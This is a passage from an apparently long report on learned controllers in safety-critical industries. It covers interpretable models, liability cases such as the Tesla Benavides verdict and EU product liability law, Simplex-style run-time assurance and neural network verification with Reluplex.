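Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can read. She objects to the common practice of training an unreadable model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. Her readable models have a restricted form. For example, they may use only a few variables or have an output that must rise with a particular input.

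Part of her argument is logical. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.

When a simple explanation doesn't match all of a controller's decisions, it matters which ones it misses. Suppose a network makes a decision every five minutes, or 8,640 times in a 30-day month, and the explanation matches 99% of them. The remaining 86 decisions cover about seven hours. They could be scattered harmlessly through the month or all fall on the night the reactor nearly overheated.

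An explanation can also predict the output correctly for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is a tool that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even if the tool never used race. Similarly, cooling water in a plant usually warms with the weather, so an explanation based on outdoor temperature might match the output of a controller that reads water temperature. If the water sensor failed, that explanation would lead engineers to check the wrong instrument.

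Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

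Reading a model can reveal problems in its training data. A network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They did survive more often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors can spot and correct such a rule in a readable model. A controller trained on plant records could make a similar mistake. If operators always increase cooling when a reactor runs hot, more cooling will coincide with higher temperatures in the records.

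Rudin's argument should apply better to process control than to camera images, because temperatures, pressures and flows are meaningful quantities. But her evidence comes from one-off predictions. A controller's action changes the next measurement it receives, so small errors can build up. Researchers therefore have to test readable controllers in operation.

### Learning an equation that balances a pole

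Hein and colleagues ran such a test in simulation, on the classic benchmark of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They gave every method the same 10,000 recorded moves and let none practise on the benchmark itself. Several methods trained instead on a neural network that imitated the cart.

The team used genetic programming to learn equations. The computer generates many candidate formulas, scores each one on the imitation cart, keeps the best and swaps parts between them to create the next generation. At each step, a controller's penalty is zero if the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near its target, 0.1 outside that region and 1 after a failure. Later steps count slightly less. The table gives the total over 100 steps, so lower is better.

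| Controller | Readable | Penalty on the imitation cart | Penalty on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, tuned by hand | Yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Neural network | No | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Learned equations | Yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Learned if-then rules | Yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Replanning at every step | No | 1.25 | 4.20 |

The readable policies performed at least as well as the neural network, and about 4–5% better on the benchmark. Replanning, which resembles MPC with a learned model, did best on the imitation cart but worst of these five on the benchmark, probably because it exploited the imitation's errors.

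The scores for equations and rules are for the best policies of any length, but a very short equation scored 2.73:

force = 6.98θ + 2ω + x + 0.94v

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω is its rate of change, and x and v are the cart's position and speed. An engineer can see that the controller mainly pushes the cart the way the pole is leaning, and can check its stability with ordinary methods.

Simplifying further did worsen performance. A policy with two if-then rules scored 2.72 (lower is better) when it used all four measurements and 3.30, about 21% worse, when it used only three.

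The team also learned an equation for a real cart with cheap, noisy sensors, from about 17,000 samples recorded while a person drove it with a gamepad. The first equation they tried balanced the pole:

force = 25θ(t) − θ(t−9) / (0.65 + ω(t−8)) + x(t−7) + v(t−1)

The numbers in brackets count time steps into the past. An engineer who reads the formula carefully will notice that the second term grows without limit as ω approaches −0.65. The pole may never move that fast, but the engineer now knows to check, or to limit the term. Months of successful balancing might never have revealed this, which is good evidence that reading a design can find faults that testing misses.

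The experiment refutes the idea that a learned controller has to be unreadable, but it doesn't show that equations can replace networks in general. Balancing a pole takes four measurements and a nearly linear rule, while a distillation unit may need dozens of measurements. The advantage over PID also means little, because the PID controller was tuned by a standard manual method and not for this penalty. Still, a developer who wants to use a network on a small problem should try an equation first.

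### Whether explanations are accurate and help operators

When a controller needs a large network, developers have to rely on methods that explain the network after training. Cinà and colleagues reviewed seven criticisms of these methods in healthcare and accepted much of the technical case against them. Noise or deliberate manipulation can fool the methods, and different methods can give inconsistent explanations, with no objective standard for deciding which is right. Users also tend to believe explanations that confirm what they already think.

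Cinà and colleagues see these problems as reasons to improve the methods and train users, though they still prefer a simple, readable model where one is possible. They draw a comparison with significance tests, which researchers often misuse but science has not abandoned. That is a fair reason to continue the research. But their article is weak support for relying on explanations in a control room, because it reviews arguments and does not measure how often trained users catch a wrong output.

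How useful an explanation is depends on the type of data. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network, but not how the network used them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog. Cinà and colleagues are more hopeful about medical records, where a doctor can judge whether a high glucose reading is a sensible reason for a prediction. Plant measurements are closer to medical records in this respect. However, the example methods in EASA's 2024 guidance are mainly for images. The agency asks developers to ensure that explanations are valid but does not specify how to show this.

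Even an accurate explanation may not help an operator catch mistakes. In a September 2026 paper, EASA warned that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Its 2024 guidance treats explanation as one of many influences on trust, along with training and past experience. The agency also notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust. Developers who judge explanations by how much users trust the system could therefore favor the wrong ones.

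In an invented example, an operator reviews 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 85 | 91 |

With explanations, the operator accepts more recommendations and makes more correct decisions, but also lets through seven wrong recommendations instead of five. If a wrong recommendation could cause an explosion, the explanations have made the plant more dangerous. A developer can test for this by inserting wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many of them operators catch with and without explanations. Until someone has run this test for a particular controller, its safety case should not count an operator with an explanation as a protective layer.

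### What testing can replace

Plant engineers can confirm that a network saves steam without knowing why it does. Testing can replace explanation for any result that engineers can measure in a trial at reasonable cost, including error rates at the less strict assurance levels. The FAA's list of measurable properties, such as sensitivity to small input changes, relies on this. Engineers can also test the warnings that operators receive by feeding in conditions from outside the design domain and counting how many trigger an alert.

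Testing cannot replace explanation when engineers have to decide what to test. They could use the equation for the real cart to find a specific speed to check, but they can't do that with a large network's weights. This matters most at DAL A. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures when developers cannot gain full insight into a model. This is sensible because developers don't have to pretend that an approximate explanation is complete.

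After an accident, recordings and replay can replace much of the explanation an investigator needs. For example, investigators can use them to establish that a false pressure reading changed the outcome. Before putting the controller back into service, however, the developer also needs to know how many other combinations of readings would produce the same mistake, which recordings and replay cannot establish.

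Operators need to know what the controller is trying to do, when it is outside its limits and how to take over. Testing before service cannot replace that information, but developers can provide it without making the weights readable. Operators' inability to read a network is therefore a weak reason to keep it off an ordinary process loop with an independent shutdown system, though there is a much stronger reason to keep a network away from an airliner's control surfaces if assessors cannot read it.

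## Liability: who pays when a safer system causes an accident

A learned controller can pass its trials, satisfy its assessor and suit its operators, and still not be installed because of who would pay if it failed. Premise 5 is that whoever decides to install the controller gains more than they risk. The decision may belong to a manufacturer, a plant owner or a single engineer, and a system that reduces harm overall can leave any of them worse off.

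### A safer fleet that costs its maker more

In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cars, accidents injure 100 people a year, at an average cost of €100,000 per injury. Drivers are liable for 95 of the injuries and the manufacturer for five. The manufacturer then installs a learned system that needs no driver. Injuries fall to 20 a year, but the manufacturer is liable for all of them, so at the same average cost its annual liability rises from €500,000 to €2 million.

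| | Human drivers | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | 100 | 20 |
| Total cost | €10 million | €2 million |
| Paid by drivers' insurers | €9.5 million | 0 |
| Paid by the maker | €0.5 million | €2 million |

Harm falls by 80% while the maker's bill quadruples. A maker that looked only at its own bill would keep the human drivers.

The maker can change that result by charging owners more. Its costs rise by €150 per car per year, while owners save €950 in insurance, so any extra yearly charge between those figures leaves both better off. This works only if insurers cut premiums promptly, and they may want several years of claims data first. It also fails if courts award much more against a company than against a driver. Owners would pay at most €9.5 million extra, and the maker was already paying €0.5 million, so the 20 injuries can cost up to €500,000 each before the maker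 is worse off.

A single award of €240 million would wipe out 30 years of this fleet's savings, at €8 million a year. A maker with ten million such cars would save €8 billion a year and could pay the award out of that. Rare, very large awards therefore deter small companies most, unless an insurer will cover the awards.

A statutory scheme can spread the cost instead. In 1986 the US Congress created one for childhood vaccines, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The scheme pays compensation from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and injured people must apply to it before they can sue the maker. In the invented fleet, a levy of €200 per car would cover all 20 injuries. But a flat levy would give the maker little reason to reduce injuries further, so the rate would have to depend on each maker's record.

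The problem is smaller where the buyer already pays for accidents. A chemical company is usually liable for an explosion at its plant whichever controller caused it, so a safer controller reduces what it pays. Airlines are in a similar position on international flights, where they must compensate injured passengers up to a set amount even when they were not at fault. The shift in liability mainly affects suppliers, such as carmakers and the companies that sell control systems.

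### Negligence, defect and industry custom

Injured people usually sue under one of two kinds of law. In negligence, they must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and that this caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose an alarm costs €20,000 a year and would remove a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a €50 million explosion. P · L is then €50,000, so a plant that leaves the alarm out is negligent. Courts rarely have figures this good and use the formula only as a guide.

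In product liability cases, courts judge the product instead of the maker's conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) explains that Florida's courts use two tests. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unsafe. A good overall safety record is therefore only a partial defence. If a learned controller has fewer accidents than the one it replaced, a claimant can hardly argue that the maker should have kept the old one, but can still argue that the maker should have given the new one a backup controller or tighter operating limits.

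Defendants often argue that they followed industry practice or a recognised standard. Courts treat both as evidence of reasonable care, but neither is conclusive. This favours conventional controllers, because a plant owner with PID loops can point to thousands of similar plants. The first owner of a learned controller has no industry practice to cite, and the relevant standards are mostly unfinished, so that owner could have a weaker legal defence even if the plant is safer.

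### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features.

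In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the couple's losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, making it liable for about $43 million of that amount. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Electrek (2026) describes the verdict as the first major win for plaintiffs in a lawsuit over an Autopilot death. Courts had dismissed many similar cases and Tesla had settled others, according to Fortune (2025).

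The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these features was customary in 2019. It adds that the verdict discourages safety technology, because Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance.

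That is a fair warning about incentives, but a carmaker can also respond by adding the missing features. The case is weak evidence that courts punish software for being learned, because a system written entirely by hand could have had the same alleged defects.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that August. The Chinese outlet 快科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in March.

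The appeal is partly about how large the punitive damages can be. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. The trial court applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters argue that the cap should apply only to Tesla's share, which would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of that share, for a total of about $85 million. Even $85 million is more than the settlement Tesla refused. But in 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*.

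### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers software, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The maker is liable without proof of negligence, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive makes that proof easier. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the accident, is likely. The court must then presume whichever the claimant has shown to be likely, and the maker can try to prove otherwise. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. Courts must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence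 after a court orders it to. Under these rules, the maker of a network that nobody can interpret may find it hard to rebut the presumption. Explanations and recorded data could therefore be very useful in court, even when they have limited value to an operator.

Several other provisions in the directive affect learned controllers:

- The maker stays liable for defects that arise after sale through software it controls, including a system's continued learning.
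- A plant that retrains a supplier's network can become its legal manufacturer. This happens if the change goes beyond what the supplier's risk assessment foresaw and increases the danger, unless product safety law sets a different threshold.
- A company that builds a controller for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.
- Compensation covers injured people and their private property, but not property used only for business. An injured worker could claim, while the owner of a wrecked reactor would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other law.

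Together these rules give plants a legal reason to prefer frozen networks and to leave retraining to the supplier. Makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that might suit a rare fault in a network. Courts have not yet decided how far it extends to machine learning. The preamble points against a broad reading, because it says that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Countries may also remove the defence, and *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

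The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law still covers older ones. Each member state must pass its own law by then, and many will be late. Reed Smith found in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

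A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence, including those who sue a company that uses AI rather than its maker. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and the centre-right opposed them. For now, someone who accuses a plant owner of negligently running a learned controller has to rely on ordinary national law.

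### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish points out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency, though many accounts concentrated on their mistakes. Another example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light showed the operators that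 a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a dull monitoring job that people do badly, and investigators criticised Uber's safety procedures.

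Experiments suggest that this pattern of blame is common. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed the driver more than the car when the two shared control and both made mistakes. The Benavides jury also put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but it still awarded damages against the carmaker, so a driver's distraction does not always protect the maker from liability.

If an operator supervising a learned controller in a process plant leaves it on and the reactor overheats, investigators will ask why nobody stepped in. That is much worse for the operator than switching the controller off too early and losing the plant the savings it would have produced. It therefore makes sense for the operator to take over whenever the process approaches a limit, as many operators already do with conventional controllers. Pilots have a similar reason to distrust a system that works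 alone until it suddenly needs help.

If a human stays formally in charge, the maker of a control system can often meet a lower assurance level and share the blame after an accident. Liability may therefore encourage makers to sell supervised systems, even where people supervise badly.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to deal with both the shift in liability towards manufacturers and the risk that human operators are blamed for an automated system's failures. Under a 2018 law, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first. It can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect, and the two companies, which have experts and lawyers, can argue about the cause. The law doesn't reduce what the manufacturer eventually owes,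 but insurers can spread the cost and may prefer to settle minor claims rather than analyse a neural network for each one.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answerable to the regulator for how an authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They must still respond to a prompt to take over, and they remain responsible for things like insurance. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver.

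The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so it has no record yet. Its success will depend heavily on how requests to take over work. If a car gives the user only a few seconds' notice in a complicated situation and the user's immunity then ends, the user will again take the blame for the system's failure. Northern Ireland must implement the EU's new product liability rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

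### The engineer who signs

The person who approves a new controller often has less to gain from it than the company does. In an invented example, a plant's old controller would cause a major accident once in 1,000 years, and a learned one would halve that rate and save €200,000 a year. If the old controller causes an accident, there is a 5% chance that managers blame the engineer who kept it. If the new one does, the chance is 80%, because the engineer signed off on the change. Being blamed would cost the engineer €500,000 in lost earnings.

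| | Old controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major accident per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that the engineer takes the blame | 5% | 80% |
| Engineer's expected loss per year | €25 | €200 |

The plant becomes safer, but the engineer's personal risk rises eightfold. The expected loss is still only €200, so a small bonus would cover it if the engineer trusted these numbers and cared only about averages. But few people would think about the end of their career in averages, and nobody can confirm the accident rate from a trial. Unnecessary shutdowns may matter more in practice, because they happen more often and their cost comes out of the engineer's own budget.

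People tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful inaction. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would refuse a vaccine for a child even when the vaccine was less likely than the disease to kill the child. After an accident, a manager who thinks this way will blame an engineer who changed the controller more than one who left it alone.

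A company can narrow the gap by having a group approve the change, recording the reasons, and judging the decision by what the engineers knew at the time. The six months of advisory use at Yokkaichi probably helped, since whoever approved direct control could cite the record from that period. I have found no good measurement of how often engineers reject a controller for fear of blame, so fear of blame remains only a plausible explanation.

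### Whether liability deters adoption

Economists have found that liability's effect on new technology depends on how heavy the liability is. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending by American manufacturers, perhaps because companies invested in safer products. Very high costs were associated with less spending. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later studied the effects of lawsuits over jaw implants in the United States, which made suppliers of implant materials fear huge claims. Some suppliers withdrew, and patenting of new implants fell sharply. A supplier that earns a few dollars from a part has little reason to risk a multimillion-dollar lawsuit, and the maker of a small software component for a refinery could reason the same way.

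Light aircraft are a closer example. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed liability costs. It resumed after Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Liability was probably one cause among several, since production recovered only partly, and fuel prices, a recession and a glut of used aircraft had also hurt sales.

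Some companies have accepted liability voluntarily. Volvo promised in 2015 to take full responsibility for its cars when they drove themselves, but it had no such car on sale and so faced no immediate claims. Mercedes-Benz took responsibility for Drive Pilot, which it launched in Germany in 2022, while the system was in control. The system initially worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, which limited the number and severity of likely crashes. Waymo has accepted the most responsibility, because it runs its own taxis and has no driver to share the blame. Its low injury rate also keeps claims down.

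Liability doesn't explain why some industries adopt learned controllers faster than others. Driverless taxis are growing quickly, although they move nearly all the responsibility for driving to one company. Learned controllers are still rare in ordinary process loops, where the plant owner remains responsible as before. If liability were the main obstacle, we would expect roughly the opposite. Liability clearly affects who enters a market, because Waymo's parent company can survive a verdict that would bankrupt a small supplier. But the incentives of individual engineers fit the slow adoption in plants better than the company's legal costs do.

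### When keeping the old controller becomes negligent

The same law could eventually push companies towards learned controllers. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners did not supply one. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A company therefore cannot safely rely on industry custom as a defence once a better device is cheap and proven.

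British employers face a stricter version of this duty. They must reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a learned controller costs €100,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a €100 million accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected benefit is €50,000 a year. A plant could decline to install the controller under Hand's formula, but it might have to install it under the British rule, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

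The safety benefit of a learned controller is hard to prove. By the rule of three, a plant would need 6,000 accident-free years to show a rate below one accident in 2,000 years. The published results from Yokkaichi and Fadhili concern energy and materials, so they give a court no reason to find the use of a PID loop negligent. Manufacturers also have some protection in Europe, where the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

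The argument is stronger for cars, where injury data accumulate quickly. A taxi company that kept human drivers after a proven driverless system became available at a similar price could one day face a claim like the one against the tug owner. Regulators may act before the courts do. The EU already requires automatic emergency braking in new cars, so a carmaker there can't defend leaving it out as industry custom.

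## Limiting and verifying a learned controller

Engineers can guard against a learned controller's rare, dangerous mistakes in three ways. They can add equipment that overrides it in time, prove that the network never makes certain mistakes, or give it a job in which its mistakes do little harm. If these methods preserved most of the controller's performance, safety-critical industries would have much less reason to resist learned controllers.

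### The Simplex architecture

Unlike a plant's shutdown system, run-time assurance usually keeps the machine running, but under a different controller. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. It has four parts:

- The primary controller performs well, but nobody fully trusts it. It could be a neural network.
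- The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe.
- The monitor watches the machine and the command that the primary controller proposes.
- The switching rule decides whose command reaches the machine.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in essentially this form:

command = primary's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set

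command = backup's command, otherwise

The safe set is smaller than the set of states that break no limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. A state counts as safe only if the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. For a car at distance d from the wall that can brake at a rate a, this means

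speed ≤ √(2 · a · d)

If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the highest safe speed at 40 metres is 20 metres per second.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety verification. That would help with systems that developers retrain often, like the learned chiller controller. Under Simplex, the safety evidence concerns the monitor and the backup, which stay the same.

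### What caution costs on a tank

Suppose a tank must never be more than 90% full. Its level can rise by 2 percentage points a minute, and the backup needs 3 minutes to stop the rise because the inlet valve closes slowly. The level may climb another 6 points after the switch, so the monitor must switch by 84%:

switching level = limit − (fastest rise × time the backup needs)

If the monitor reads the level only once a minute, it must also account for how far the level could rise between readings. If the level is at 83% and rising at full speed, it would be at 85% by the next reading, so the monitor must switch now.

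The engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the level drops below 84%, it may fill the tank again, and the two controllers could alternate for hours. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until the level falls further, for example to 78%.

The figures for the rise and the backup's delay are estimates, so a careful engineer will choose pessimistic ones. Suppose the plant benefits from a high level, and the level normally swings 2 points above and below its setpoint. The setpoint must then stay at least 2 points below the switching level.

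| Assumed fastest rise (points per minute) | Assumed time the backup needs | Switching level | Highest practical setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 min | 84% | 82% |
| 3 | 4 min | 78% | 76% |
| 4 | 5 min | 70% | 68% |

If the old PID loop ran at 75%, the learned controller gains 7 points under the first set of assumptions, gains only 1 under the second, and does worse than the old loop under the third. The tank is the same in every row, so a plant could recover some of the lost performance by measuring how fast the level really rises and how quickly the valve closes.

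Engineers can also make the monitor less crude by mapping the safe set in advance or by having the monitor simulate the backup's response from the present state at every step. Mapping in advance requires little computing in service, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that for complex machines the mapped set may be far smaller than the true one. Simulation copes better with changing conditions, but its forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

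Another option is a safety filter, which changes the primary's command as little as necessary instead of replacing it. On the tank, it might cut a requested valve opening from 60% to 45%. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that such filters must solve an optimisation problem while running and can make the command chatter, or jump rapidly back and forth. They kept Simplex for mobile robots and gave it several backups, each with its own safe region for the current conditions. This system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose primary controller had learned by imitation.

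### ASTM F3269 and flight tests

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269. ASTM International published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how to surround a "complex function", which could be a neural network, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers can then concentrate the strictest assurance work on those surrounding parts. The standard is voluntary, so an aviation authority still has to decide whether a particular design is good enough.

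The run-time assurance system with the best service record, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes over from human pilots. It predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground and, at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

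Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* adds that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a controllable aircraft is flown into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, but the rescues are strong evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can make up for an unreliable primary controller. Auto GCAS has an unusually easy fallback, though, because the sky above a diving aircraft is nearly always empty.

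The closest test with learned controllers used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The learned agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a video by the US military research agency DARPA, reports that the aircraft had fail-safes and never violated human norms for safe flight. DARPA (2023) says that the aircraft carried a safety pilot who could take over, and that it behaved somewhat differently in flight than in simulation.

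These flights show that a team can change learned software quickly when other protection is in place. They provide little evidence about rare failures, because by the rule of three, 21 flights without a violation only exclude a violation rate above one in seven flights. The programme has since grown. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

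Two other projects tested the safety layer itself. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a filter on the X-62A completed all 14 of its test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The primary controller was again a human, though, and a network might produce rapid sequences of commands that no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The filter steered the simulated aircraft away from another in its path.

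### Proving that a network never makes a given mistake

Formal verification examines the network directly. An engineer states a range of inputs and a property that the output must have, and a program then answers this question:

Is there any input x in the range for which the output N(x) breaks the property?

If the verification program finds an input that violates the property, the engineer has a concrete example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody tested.

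Verifying a network is hard because of its nonlinear steps. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU is off when z is negative and on when z is positive, and the arithmetic is simple in either case. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

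Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Reluplex calculates the possible range of each z and considers both cases only when it has to. Suppose z = 2a − b + 3, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2. Then z is between 1 and 5, so that ReLU is always on and needs no splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that they had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before calculations like this settled the rest.

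Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was then in development. The system reads the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. The original version looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

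One property was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to. The table compares Reluplex's results on ten such properties with those of the best programs in 2026. The 2026 results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) and cover a slightly larger set of checks.

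| | Reluplex, 2017 | Best three programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 171 | 186 |
| Property proved | 130 | 139 |
| Property violated | 36 | 47 |
| Unfinished | 5 | 0 |
| Time | 50 hours for one of the proofs | Less than two minutes per check |

Developers could therefore repeat every proof after retraining a network of this size, which was hardly practical in 2017. The field has also grown. Eight teams entered the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results cover 13 programs.

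Verification programs can now settle some questions about a controller and its machine together. Two programs settled all 80 questions about the stability of a small neural controller for a simplified drone, whose physics was modeled by a second network. No other program settled more than nine. On a set of difficult image-recognition problems, the best program settled 38 of 60. Verification therefore suits process and flight controllers with a few meaningful inputs better than camera-based controllers in cars.

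### What a proof leaves out

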